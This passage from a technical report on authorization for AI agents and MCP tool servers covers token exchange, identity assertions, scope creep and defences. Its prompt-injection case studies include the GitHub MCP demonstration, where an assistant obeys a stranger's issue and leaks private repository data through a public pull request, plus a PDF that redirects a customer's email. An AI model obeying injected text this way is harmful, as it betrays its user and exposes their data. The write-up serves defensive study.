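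Removing sessions takes away an identifier that attackers could steal and developers could mistake for a credential. It also stops a server from relying on a check made at the start of a session. But the server can still store one caller's authorization in memory and use it for the next. Stateless servers can also mix up callers who share one server object, as in the TypeScript library's October flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes an earlier leak of this kind in the same library, mostly in stateless deployments.

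The change also means that a defence proposed by Huang and colleagues is out of date. They recommend tying each authorization to a session that the server creates during MCP's opening handshake, but the July revision removed both the session and the handshake. A server can still apply their principle by tying the authorization to the verified user on each request.

Many tools still need to remember something between calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that the server create a handle, such as the number of a shopping basket, which the model then passes back as an ordinary argument. Handles can recreate the old problem:

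1. A personnel manager asks for a salary report that takes several minutes to prepare.
2. The tool server confirms that she may read salaries, starts the report using hr_tools and returns a handle for it.
3. She shares the conversation with Ben's team, and the handle is in the text.
4. Ben asks his assistant to open the report, and it sends the handle with his own valid token.
5. The tool server finds the report by its handle and returns it without checking whose it is.

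The server has now applied the manager's authorization to Ben. Users rarely saw the header that carried session identifiers, but handles end up in chat logs and in the prompts that one agent writes for another. Alexander calls this a change in exposure, not a new type of vulnerability.

MCP's guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing the data under both the handle and the user's ID, with the ID taken from the verified token. Ben's request would then return nothing. The server should also recheck that the manager may read salaries, in case she has changed jobs since ordering the report.

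A server without authentication can check only the handle a caller presents. Alexander recommends that such servers use handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. Anyone who finds a handle in a chat log can still use it until it expires.

The new protocol has a second value that clients return to the server. If a tool needs the user's confirmation partway through a call, the server can send the call's unfinished state to the client, which sends it back with the user's answer. In the maintainers' example, a user confirms the deletion of three files, and the state contains the file names in an encoding that anyone can read and change. A malicious client could replace them with the names of other files, so a server that relies on such a value has to sign it or check the caller's permissions again.

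Perhaps few servers ever relied on sessions for access control. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 open-source repositories in which a language model classified 2.5% as storing application data by session and 0.5% as tying authentication to the session. Those servers can stay on the older protocol until their developers rewrite them, so session flaws will persist for some time.

### When one account is enough

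A shared account is reasonable when every permitted caller may see everything the account can read. Gurnani's examples are a weather service and a search of public documentation. An internal staff directory can also use a shared account. Ben's company could give the general assistant an account that reads only names and job titles, and provide salaries only through a separate server for personnel managers.

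An agent that doesn't act for a specific user can also have its own account. Gurnani describes a nightly job that files summary tickets. The job needs narrow, fixed permissions and shouldn't impersonate an employee. When it uses its own account, the log correctly shows the job as the author.

A shared account is harder to justify for writing data than for reading it. If everyone may edit a document, the shared account gives nobody extra access to it, but the upstream log can't show who made a mistake. Microsoft considers a shared credential sufficient for some simple applications, but says that a database with sensitive data often needs to identify the real caller.

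The operator should still control who can call the server, even if its data is public. Callers share the server's request limits and costs, and a function like Grafana's could give them access to the server's network.

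## How can a tool call carry the authority of the person who asked for it?

The calendar can enforce Ana's limits only if the request it receives carries a credential in her name. An operator can store a calendar token for each user, exchange the token that arrives with each call for a calendar token, or rely on the user's employer to vouch for her to the calendar provider. These designs differ in who holds the credentials and who decides what Ana's assistant may do.

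### Storing a token for every user

With an OAuth proxy, Ana connects her calendar once, and the tool server keeps her calendar access token and refresh token. When she asks what she has on Thursday, the tool server reads her user ID from the verified tool-server token, looks up the calendar access token stored under that ID and sends it to the calendar, which applies Ana's permissions.

The calendar provider needs to support only ordinary OAuth, so this works with most services that let users connect other applications. But in a company, every employee has to connect every service. The Model Context Protocol maintainers add that security teams can't set a common policy, and that employees can connect a personal account to a work tool.

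### Trading one token for another

With token exchange, the tool server doesn't need a store of calendar tokens. It takes the token that came with Ana's call to the authorization server and gets back a different one for the calendar. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the 2020 standard for this, define the main fields of the request:

| Field | What the tool server puts in it |
|---|---|
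| subject_token | The token that arrived with Ana's call |
| actor_token | A token that identifies the tool server (optional) |
| resource or audience | The calendar's web address, or the name by which the authorization server knows it |
| scope | Permission to read entries |

Suppose Ana's employer runs the tool server and the calendar behind one authorization server. Her assistant sends a token whose audience is the tool server. The tool server checks it, sends the exchange request and proves its own identity with its client secret. If the authorization server's policy allows this tool server to act for Ana at the calendar, it issues a token with these claims:

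```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://cal.example.com",
  "scope": "read",
  "act": { "sub": "https://tools.example.net" }
}
```

The token lists Ana as the subject, the tool server as the actor, and the calendar as the audience. The tool server sends it to the calendar, which returns Thursday's entries. Unlike a token that the server passed on unchanged, this one identifies the server as the caller, and the payroll system should reject it because its audience is the calendar.

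The actor field is optional. If the tool server sends no actor token, the new token names only Ana, and the calendar can't tell the tool server from her. Jones and colleagues call this "impersonation", and use "delegation" when the token identifies both. Even when the tool server identifies itself, the authorization server may leave the actor out of the new token.

The standard has no consent page. The authorization server decides whether to allow an exchange according to its own policy, and it can also check Ana's token for a "may_act" claim, which names a party that may act for her. Jones and colleagues warn against accepting exchange requests from programs that don't authenticate, because anyone with a stolen token could then use it to get others.

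Token exchange works only if the calendar accepts tokens from the authorization server that made the exchange. This is easy to arrange inside one company, but an outside calendar provider has no reason to accept tokens from Ana's employer unless the two have agreed to it.

### Letting the employer vouch for Ana

Many companies already have part of such an agreement, because their staff sign in to outside services through an identity provider, which handles sign-in for all of the company's applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft standard also known as Cross App Access, extends the services' trust in that provider from signing in to reading data.

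In the simplest case, the calendar provider runs its own tool server and its own authorization server:

1. Ana signs in to her assistant through her employer's identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for an assertion addressed to the calendar's authorization server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and, if Ana's role permits the access, signs the assertion.
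4. The assistant presents the assertion to the calendar's authorization server, along with its own client credential. That server checks both, applies its own rules and returns an access token.
5. The assistant uses the access token to ask the tool server for Thursday's entries.

The assertion in step 3 contains claims like these, plus an expiry time and a unique number:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
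  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://auth.calendar.example",
  "client_id": "assistant",
  "resource": "https://tools.calendar.example",
  "scope": "read"
}
```

Here the assertion's audience is the authorization server, so it doesn't work at the calendar. Its client ID must match the program that presents the assertion, so a thief would also need the assistant's credential.

An administrator gives consent in this design. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, argues that administrators should manage a company's access to outside applications and employees shouldn't have to approve each connection. Ana sees no consent page for the calendar, and her browser never carries an authorization code from the calendar's server, so the one-click attacks on OAuth proxies have no code to redirect. But she also gets no chance to refuse, because an administrator who enables a tool for her department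 connects it for everyone there, including people who would rather not have an agent read their calendars.

The calendar's authorization server shouldn't issue a refresh token. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a page in the documentation for its Python library, explains that a refresh token would stop the identity provider from deciding whether access continues. Without one, how quickly the employer can cut someone off depends on how long the access token lasts. In the draft's examples, an assertion lasts five minutes, but the access token issued in exchange for it lasts a day. In the Python example, both last five minutes.

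The Python client also doesn't let a tool server choose the authorization server. The developer has to configure it in advance, so a malicious tool server can't send the client to one that an attacker controls. MCP doesn't require this precaution.

MCP adopted the grant as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Carleton (2026) declared it stable on 18 June in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. At launch, Okta was the only identity provider. Anthropic's Claude products and the code editor Visual Studio Code supported the extension as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it as servers. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, administrators can also require a tool to connect only through the identity provider, which keeps out personal accounts. Five days after the launch, Okta (2026)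 listed more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access, including the open-source identity provider Keycloak. Okta sells the identity service that this design relies on, and its list doesn't show how many customers use the feature. The extension's MCP interest group notes that the extension is useful only when the identity provider, client and authorization server all work together.

The extension covers only the connection from the assistant to the tool server. If a third company runs the tool server, as in Ana's original setup, the server still needs a credential for the calendar. It can't reuse her assertion, because the draft forbids presenting one at a second authorization server. It can't use her ID token either, because the identity provider accepts an ID token only from the application it was issued to. The tool server would need its own sign-in arrangement with Ana's employer and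 a new assertion, or it would have to go back to storing a calendar token for her.

### What an attacker would gain

The table compares the three designs, with the calendar provider running its own tool server in the last column.

| | Stored tokens | Token exchange | Identity assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool server stores | Access and refresh tokens for every user | Its own client credential, and user tokens for a short time | No separate calendar token |
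| Who consents | Ana | Whoever sets the authorization server's policy | Her employer's administrator |
| What the calendar's log can show | Ana and the tool server | Ana, and the tool server if the token names an actor | Ana and the assistant |
| What control of the tool server gives an attacker | The calendars of all connected users | The calendars of people who call during the break-in, and other services if policy allows | The access tokens of people who call, and any calendar data the server can reach by itself |
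| What control of the identity provider gives an attacker | Any account that staff open by signing in through it | A token for any user at any service that trusts it | An assertion for any employee at any service that trusts it |

Token exchange helps protect users who aren't making calls during an attack. An attacker who takes over the tool server can't read Ana's calendar until she makes a call, unless the server has kept a token of hers that still works. When she does make a call, the attacker can use the server's client credential to exchange her incoming token for access to any other service the policy permits. A policy that lets the server get tokens only for the calendar prevents this.

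Identity assertions move much of the risk to the assistant. It holds Ana's ID token, perhaps a refresh token from the identity provider, and its own credentials at each authorization server. Someone who controlled the assistant's systems could request an assertion for every tool Ana's employer had enabled.

An attacker who controls the identity provider can usually already sign in as Ana to the same services, so the new grant adds less danger in that case than it might appear from the table. The draft also requires the client to authenticate separately, so a forged assertion is useless without a client's credential.

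A 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID shows the danger when services accept tokens that can impersonate anyone. In *One Token to rule them all*, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema describes undocumented "Actor tokens" that Microsoft's services used among themselves. An old API failed to validate them properly, so Mollema could have taken over almost any organisation's Entra ID directory. He reported the flaw on 14 July and Microsoft patched it three days later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Harris (2025), in *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*, reports no sign that anyone had exploited it. Token exchange and Cross App Access depend on the same kind of validation, although the flaw was in neither.

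### A gateway for mixed methods

A company can rarely use one design for all its services, because they accept different credentials. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a company whose teams had built dozens of tool servers within a year. Some had no authentication, some used one fixed key for all callers, and a few used OAuth. When an employee left, somebody had to contact each team to remove that person's access.

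The company put a gateway in front of all the tool servers, and callers sign in to it through the company's identity provider. For each call, the gateway decides whether the caller may use the tool server and finds the credential for the service behind that server. The tool servers no longer run OAuth flows and only verify the gateway's tokens with a shared library. The service that holds the calendar entries or mailboxes, not the gateway, decides which ones a person may open.

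The gateway can exchange Ana's company sign-in token for a calendar token if the calendar's authorization server allows it. If not, Ana authorizes access in her browser. The gateway then keeps the calendar token and gives her assistant a session handle to send with later calls. Someone who steals the handle can't use it directly with the calendar, but could use it at the gateway unless the gateway also checks who is presenting it.

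Kumar and colleagues divide callers into users, who are people working with an AI client, and non-users, which are programs that run unattended, such as a nightly job that compiles a team's calendar digest. Both reach a tool server through the same address, and their tokens determine which group they belong to. Users can complete a browser flow to get a token in their own name. Non-users can't do this, so they get credentials for a service account, and the gateway refuses them anything that requires a person's identity.

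This rule keeps the nightly job from becoming a confused deputy. If a faulty setting let the job obtain personal tokens, anyone who could influence the job could read private mailboxes through it. The rule depends on the gateway classifying callers correctly, which is difficult when an agent framework serves both groups. The gateway signs in service accounts with an older OAuth method in which the program sends a name and password directly. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP's rules are based, omits that method.

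Apart from the "dozens" of servers, Kumar and colleagues report no measurements: no response times, error rates or attack tests. Their paper is good evidence that a company can run such a gateway, but not that the gateway stops attacks. The clearest benefit they describe is in auditing. When a security review asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, one query of the gateway's log answered it. They found the OAuth standards easier to deal with than persuading every team to give up its own sign-in code. (The gateway also collects the whole company's credentials in one place.)

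### When nobody is at the keyboard

Suppose Ana wants a summary of her day at six every morning, while she is asleep. A program runs the job, but it reads her private calendar on her behalf. The division into users and non-users doesn't fit this case well. Under Kumar and colleagues' definition, a scheduled job is a non-user and can't have a token in Ana's name. A service account would need its own permission to read her calendar, and one that served the whole company would recreate the shared account.

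With stored tokens, the job uses her refresh token. Token exchange normally produces no refresh token, but Jones and colleagues allow one for cases where the user isn't present. The tool server then has to protect a long-lived credential again, which removes much of the advantage of exchanging tokens.

Identity assertions work better if the identity provider supports them. The assistant keeps a refresh token from the identity provider and trades it for a new assertion each morning. The identity provider checks the policy each time, so the job loses access soon after Ana changes departments or leaves. A calendar token stored in a tool server's database might keep working until somebody revokes it.

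A digest for the whole team doesn't need any one person's authority. The Model Context Protocol has a separate extension for such jobs, in which a program uses its own client ID and secret to get a token. The official Go library has supported this since version 1.6.0, according to pkg.go.dev, the Go package index. Neither authorization extension is on by default.

### When the service offers only one key

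Suppose Ana's company books meeting rooms through a service that issues one API key per customer. None of the three designs can carry her identity to that service, since it recognises only the company, so the operator has to enforce the limits on what Ana can do before attaching the key.

The gateway in Kumar and colleagues' paper uses an entitlement check. It identifies the user and attaches the service account's credential only if that person may act through the account. The gateway's log records both the person and the account, but the upstream service's log shows only the account.

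The check would have stopped Ben from seeing salaries if he wasn't entitled to use hr_tools. But if he needed that account to look up job titles, the gateway would let him through, and the database would return salaries to hr_tools as before. An operator who can get several keys should give them different permissions and check whether each user is entitled to the key they would be using. If there is only one key and it grants full access, the tool server has to limit what each person can request. Some services can create a short-lived key for each user, which avoids the problem.

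### Chains of several agents

Ana's assistant might pass her question to a planning agent, which calls the calendar tool server. If the planning agent and the tool server each exchange the token before making the next call, the authorization server can nest the actors:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://cal.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://tools.example.net",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
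  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the program making the current call, and the innermost is the earliest. Under the standard, the calendar may base its access decision on Ana and the tool server, but must not base it on the planning agent, which is listed only for information. An employer who wants to block a certain agent from accessing calendars must therefore do so when the agent requests its exchange.

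Token exchange can record the chain of authorization as nested actors, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) goes too far when it says that token exchange leaves "no record of the original authorization chain". But the authorization server doesn't have to include the nested actors, and it signs only the finished token. The planning agent never signs its own step, so anyone reading the chain later has to trust that every authorization server along the way recorded it correctly.

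A dishonest agent could exploit this by combining Ana's token with a credential from an agent uninvolved in her request. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client might use this method to obtain an assertion that overstates the actor's authority. Their draft accepts actor tokens but leaves the rules for checking them to future extensions. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned note sent to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026, argues that because an authorization server checks the two tokens separately, even an honest server could sign a chain of events that never happened. The argument comes from reading the standard, not from testing a product.

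The "may_act" claim makes such combinations harder because it specifies in Ana's token who may act for her. The standard also requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access, so services that comply won't grant it on the basis of a false history. But a false history could still lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent.

### Proposals for a verifiable record

Some proposals keep token exchange but tighten its rules. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard allows nested actors but doesn't define how systems from different vendors should preserve, extend and validate them. It defines six profiles. Some disclose the whole chain and others only part of it, because a company may not want outsiders to see all its internal agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*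 (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to describe actors across several types of token.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol takes the record out of the authorization server's hands. Its token for chains of agents is a series of signed blocks:

1. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block. It sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
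2. Each agent that delegates work adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent and the purpose. The block can narrow the permissions, but verification fails if it tries to widen them.
3. The last agent can add a block with a hash of the result and the cost of the work.

An agent can narrow a token this way without contacting any server, whereas with token exchange it has to ask the authorization server for a narrower one.

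Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Verifying the protocol's simpler token for a single call took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attacks Prakash tried, in six categories. Those are the designer's own tests, and they don't cover an agent with a valid token that follows instructions hidden in a meeting invitation and signs that step like any other.

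Getting services to accept the new tokens is harder. Until the calendar provider accepts them, a tool server or gateway can verify the chain but still needs an ordinary calendar token to fetch Ana's entries. Prakash provides working code in Python and Rust. The proposals by Prasad and colleagues (June 2026) and by McGuinness (April 2026) were individual drafts when they appeared, without the backing of the OAuth working group. Enterprise-Managed Authorization builds on the draft by Parecki and colleagues, so it has no settled way to record a chain of agents either.

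## Why do agents get more permission than they need, and what can injected text do with it?

A complete record of who delegated a task doesn't limit what the agent can do. Ana's assistant might only need to read Thursday's calendar entries, but its token might also let it delete her calendars. If the assistant then reads a stranger's text and follows instructions in it, the stranger can use any permission the token grants.

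### How a small task gets a large token

Some upstream services offer only coarse scopes. Portkey, which makes a gateway for AI applications, tells users who connect it to GitHub with a classic access token to select the scope "repo", which gives full control of private repositories. An agent that only needs to read bug reports in one private repository then gets write access to all of them. GitHub also has fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to chosen repositories, but these take more effort to set up.

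A client can't easily limit its request to the permissions it needs. A general-purpose assistant connects to tool servers that its developers have never seen, so it can't determine which of a server's scopes a task will need. Server developers sometimes make this worse by bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later permission prompts.

In *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* (2026), Sam Morrow, who leads development of GitHub's tool server, reported that most people kept the default settings and about 17% used the server's read-only mode. Many had long-lived tokens with too many permissions, stored in plain text where their agents could read them. Morrow blamed this on the difficulty of making setup both easy and secure.

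### Asking for everything on the list

The Model Context Protocol specification says clients should request only the scopes they need. It says they should request the scopes named in the tool server's first refusal or, if none are named, every scope in the server's published "scopes_supported" list.

These instructions are compatible only if the list is short. It is meant to contain the minimum for basic use, with the client requesting anything else later. But a developer could easily take "scopes_supported" to mean every scope the server supports, and the Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists publishing all of them as a common mistake. The client can't tell a minimal list from a complete one, so if the developer makes this mistake, the client asks the user for broad permissions.

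The guidance defends the fallback by saying that the authorization server and the user can decide on the consent page which permissions are appropriate. This defence is weak because Ana usually has less information than the client about what each scope does, and the same guidance warns that people abandon consent pages that list too many scopes. An authorization server may grant only some of the requested scopes, but it has no information about Ana's task either.

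### A refused write

The intended alternative is step-up authorization, in which the client starts with few permissions and asks for more when a call fails. Suppose Ana's assistant has a token that can only read her calendar:

1. Ana asks the assistant to move Thursday's dentist appointment. It calls the tool server's update function with the read-only token.
2. The tool server refuses the call and names the missing scope:

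```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="calendar:write"
```

3. The assistant combines this scope with those it has requested before and opens Ana's browser at the authorization server.
4. Ana sees a request to read and change her calendar, and approves it.
5. The assistant receives a new token and repeats the call.

The timing helps Ana judge the request. She has just asked for a change, so a request for write access makes sense. If she had only asked for a summary, the same page might alert her that something had gone wrong.

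Step 3 didn't always work this way. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* tested a server for employee records with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library. When the server refused a write, the client requested the write scope alone, and the new token could no longer read. The next read failed, so the client requested the read scope alone and lost the write scope. The browser opened new consent pages in an endless loop.

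The rules at the time expected the server to repeat the scopes the client already had. Soormally argued that a server should name only the scopes the current call needs and that the client should keep track of the rest. The July 2026 revision adopted this approach, but support in applications has been uneven. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor displayed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to approve the missing scope without logging out.

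### How the scopes pile up

Combining old and new scopes fixes the loop, but it also means that the token's permissions keep growing:

| Day | What Ana asks for | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Read Thursday's entries | read |
| Tuesday | Move an appointment | read, write |
| Wednesday | Share the calendar with a colleague | read, write, share |
| Friday | Read next week's entries | read, write, share |

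On Friday the assistant only needs to read the calendar, but its token still lets it share the calendar with anyone. After a few busy weeks, the token may be as broad as if the client had requested every permission on the first day, although Ana did see a reason for each addition.

The flow has a step for adding scopes but none for dropping them. It also combines the scopes the client previously requested, which may include some that Ana refused. Unless the client records her refusal, it can ask her for the same scope again the next time it needs something else.

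A safer client could use a read-only token for reading and get a separate, short-lived token for each write. Under the guidance, tool servers should accept tokens with reduced scopes, so this would probably work, but Ana would see more consent pages.

### Valid tokens and a stranger's instructions

In the one-click attacks on OAuth proxies, the attacker obtained a token for someone else's account. Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as instructions, doesn't require the attacker to obtain a token. As with the meeting invitation that contained instructions, Ana's own assistant makes the call with her valid token.

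In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a PDF. Instructions hidden in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid, narrowly scoped and short-lived. Kale argues that identity checks can establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. He is right, because the upstream service would receive the same request if the user had wanted the change.

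The attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of the PDF in the same stream of text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorization. On this view, filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority treats a symptom, but the limits address only part of the cause unless they depend on where the instructions came from.

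Models differ in how often they act on injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the attacker's instructions looked like a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, so these rates show how often an application would have to stop the model, not how often real attacks succeed.

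### The GitHub demonstration

The best-known example involves GitHub's official tool server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack in May 2025 using its own test account:

1. The user connected the Claude Desktop assistant to GitHub. The connection gave it access to a public repository with a small game and to several private repositories.
2. The attacker opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or suggestion, in the public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can do this. The text asked for information about the author's other projects.
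3. The user asked the assistant to look at the open issues.
4. The assistant, running Claude 4 Opus, read the attacker's issue and then read the private repositories.
5. It put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone could now read the names of the user's private projects, their salary and their plan to move to South America.

The tool server had no bug that GitHub could fix, because the user had permission to make each of these calls. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before every call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

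In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta". Step-up authorization wouldn't have interrupted the GitHub MCP attack if the user had already approved reading private repositories and opening pull requests for other work.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub (2025) announced its first related protection in August 2025. Its remote tool server now checks calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets, and blocks any call that contains one unless the user overrides the block. GitHub acknowledged that this doesn't stop leaks of other data, so a salary and a plan to move abroad would still get through.

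In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests before passing them to the model. Microsoft (2026) found real injection attempts in public repositories, including one hidden in a comment that browsers don't display. But the issue in the Invariant Labs demonstration used visible text, which the filter doesn't remove.

The same release added an optional "lockdown mode", in which the tool server hides content in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the code. This would have kept the stranger's issue away from the assistant. However, an agent in this mode can't sort bug reports from the public, which may be why someone installed it. The mode also had a flaw, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, in that a server with several users could filter content by what the first user was allowed to see.

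In January 2026, GitHub started hiding functions that a classic token's scopes don't permit, and asking OAuth users for more scopes when a call needs them (GitHub, 2026). Morrow accepts the Invariant Labs attack as valid and describes the conflict behind it as unresolved, because an agent needs both information and the ability to act to be useful.

A similar leak occurred in another GitHub product in July 2026. The security company Noma found that a crafted issue could make an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows publish the contents of a private repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow could read the organization's other repositories and post public comments. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers said no code change could fix the flaw. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured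 GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured. Both descriptions are fair, because no patch can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, and the leak also required someone to give a public-facing agent access to private code.

### How far narrow permissions help

The usual reply to Kale's argument is that an attacker can't make an agent exceed its permissions, so narrow permissions limit the damage even if nobody detects the attack. Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* applies this to GitHub. If a token covers every repository, an agent following injected text may be able to reach them all, but if the token covers only public repositories, the agent can't read private ones. That restriction would have prevented both GitHub leaks.

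Limiting an agent to its user's permissions prevents only some attacks. Chi, in *The confused deputy problem, MCP edition*, recommends replacing a shared administrator's token with the credentials of the person using the agent, and suggests that the deputy is then no longer confused. Using those credentials stops injected text from doing things that the user can't do. But the user in the GitHub demonstration was allowed to read their own private repositories, so individual credentials would not have prevented that attack.

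Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model enforces it by blocking any call that names a different repository from earlier calls. This would have stopped the assistant at step 4 of the demonstration. The company, which sells software that enforces such rules, argues that token permissions are too rigid, but its own rule is also rigid because it blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories.

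Neither approach works well when private data and strangers' text are in the same place. Ana's mailbox contains confidential letters and messages from anyone who has her address. An agent that can read the mailbox and send replies has all three parts of Willison's combination, even if its token covers only that mailbox. In Kale's example, a customer-service agent may need permission to change email addresses to do its ordinary work.

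### Separate agents and separate approvals

An operator can split such work between two agents. One reads incoming messages but can't open private files or send anything, while the other has those permissions but never sees the messages. The handoff between them is the weak point, because a free-form summary of a malicious message may repeat its instructions. Mellafe Zuvic counts a handoff from another agent among the places where an attacker's text can enter. It is safer for the first agent to pass on only a choice from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint", though the second agent then gets less information.

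Another option is to have a person approve the particular action. A scope is a lasting grant, so *MCP* (2026), published by WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, recommends tying each approval to the user, the exact function and a hash of its arguments. Without the hash, an agent could get approval for a harmless change and use it for a harmful one. The approval should also work only once and expire soon.

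MCP lets a tool server pause a call and send the user to a web page to approve an action. The server has to check who opens the page, because an attacker could start an action and send Ana the link to approve it. MCP hasn't adopted the OAuth standard for requesting proof of a recent sign-in, so operators have to build that check into their own websites.

Approvals lose their value when there are too many, as the "Always Allow" habit shows. In the SC Media commentary, Kale proposes letting an agent draft important changes freely but requiring a separate step to carry them out. In the GitHub demonstration, the most important call to interrupt was the one that published the pull request, and the user would have had to read the pull request's contents to notice the salary.

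Kale also proposes a signed digest that ties each call to the user's original request, so that a tool can refuse an operation the request didn't include. This works for "summarize this PDF", which clearly doesn't require changing an email address, but it is harder for "deal with this customer's complaint", because software would have to work out in advance what the request permits.

### What a capability would have done for Hardy's compiler

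With the capabilities that Hardy preferred, the user would have passed the compiler a reference that carried permission to write to the output file. The compiler would have used this reference for the debugging output and its own reference for the statistics file. A user who couldn't write to BILL would have had no writable reference to pass, and the name alone would not have given access to the file.

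Gallo concludes that combining a resource's name with the permission to use it rules out the classic confused deputy. The problem can return if a program keeps a capability and later uses it for an unrelated request.

Unlike a compiler, an agent often chooses its own targets. Suppose Ana gives her assistant one capability for her public repository and another for a private one, because she works on both. In an issue, a stranger tells the assistant to copy text from the private repository to the public one. The assistant presents the right capability for each call, so both succeed. The capabilities keep it out of every other repository, but they don't determine which of these two it should use. Ana, or software that the stranger can't influence, has to withhold the capability for the private repository before the assistant reads the issue.

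This would be easier if the assistant's software could narrow a token without going back to the authorization server. A macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, lets whoever holds it add restrictions. It uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key. If the issuer's key is *k*, a token with two restrictions looks like this:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "token 4711")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = ana/game")
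s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires = 10:15")
```

The software gives the agent the token's identifier, the two restrictions and s2. The agent can add a third restriction by using s2 as the next key. It can't remove the second restriction, because it would need s1, which it can't calculate from s2. The service recalculates the chain from *k*, compares the result with s2 and checks that the call meets both restrictions.

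Prakash notes that every service that verifies a macaroon needs the secret key, so it could also forge one. Macaroon restrictions are also too simple for complicated policies. Biscuit, a newer format that Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol builds on, avoids these problems with public-key signatures and a richer language for rules. With either format, trusted software has to add the restrictions before the model reads untrusted text, because a model already following an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to add them.

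### Checking what is in the call

If an agent must keep a dangerous permission, software outside the model can still check each use of it. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which functions an agent can call, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorized. In a test with LangChain and simulated payments, a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account went through. A separate check with a fixed list of approved accounts blocked the same call.

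A fixed list doesn't suit an agent that often deals with new people. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead tracks where each sensitive value came from and issues a short-lived capability for each approved call. Before issuing one for a payment, it checks whether the recipient appears in the user's request or another trusted source. It refuses if the recipient appears only in untrusted text.

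They tested this on two collections of simulated injection attacks, with 949 cases in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent:

| Tests | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

Without an attack, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. These are strong results, but the conditions were favourable. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand after reading descriptions of the tasks, but a company can't foresee everything its employees will ask for. They also ran each test only once and didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence.

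Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o only changed the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used values that the policy didn't protect or fields it hadn't marked as untrusted. Stricter policies would catch more of these but also block more legitimate work. For example, if Ana asks her assistant to pay a new supplier, the account number may appear only in the supplier's invoice, and the system will refuse the payment unless the policy marks that part of the invoice as trusted.

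## Why do API keys sit in configuration files, and what replaces them?

Checks on an agent's tool calls don't help once an attacker has copied the credential. With a local tool server, copying it can be as easy as reading a text file on the user's computer.

### One file, several keys

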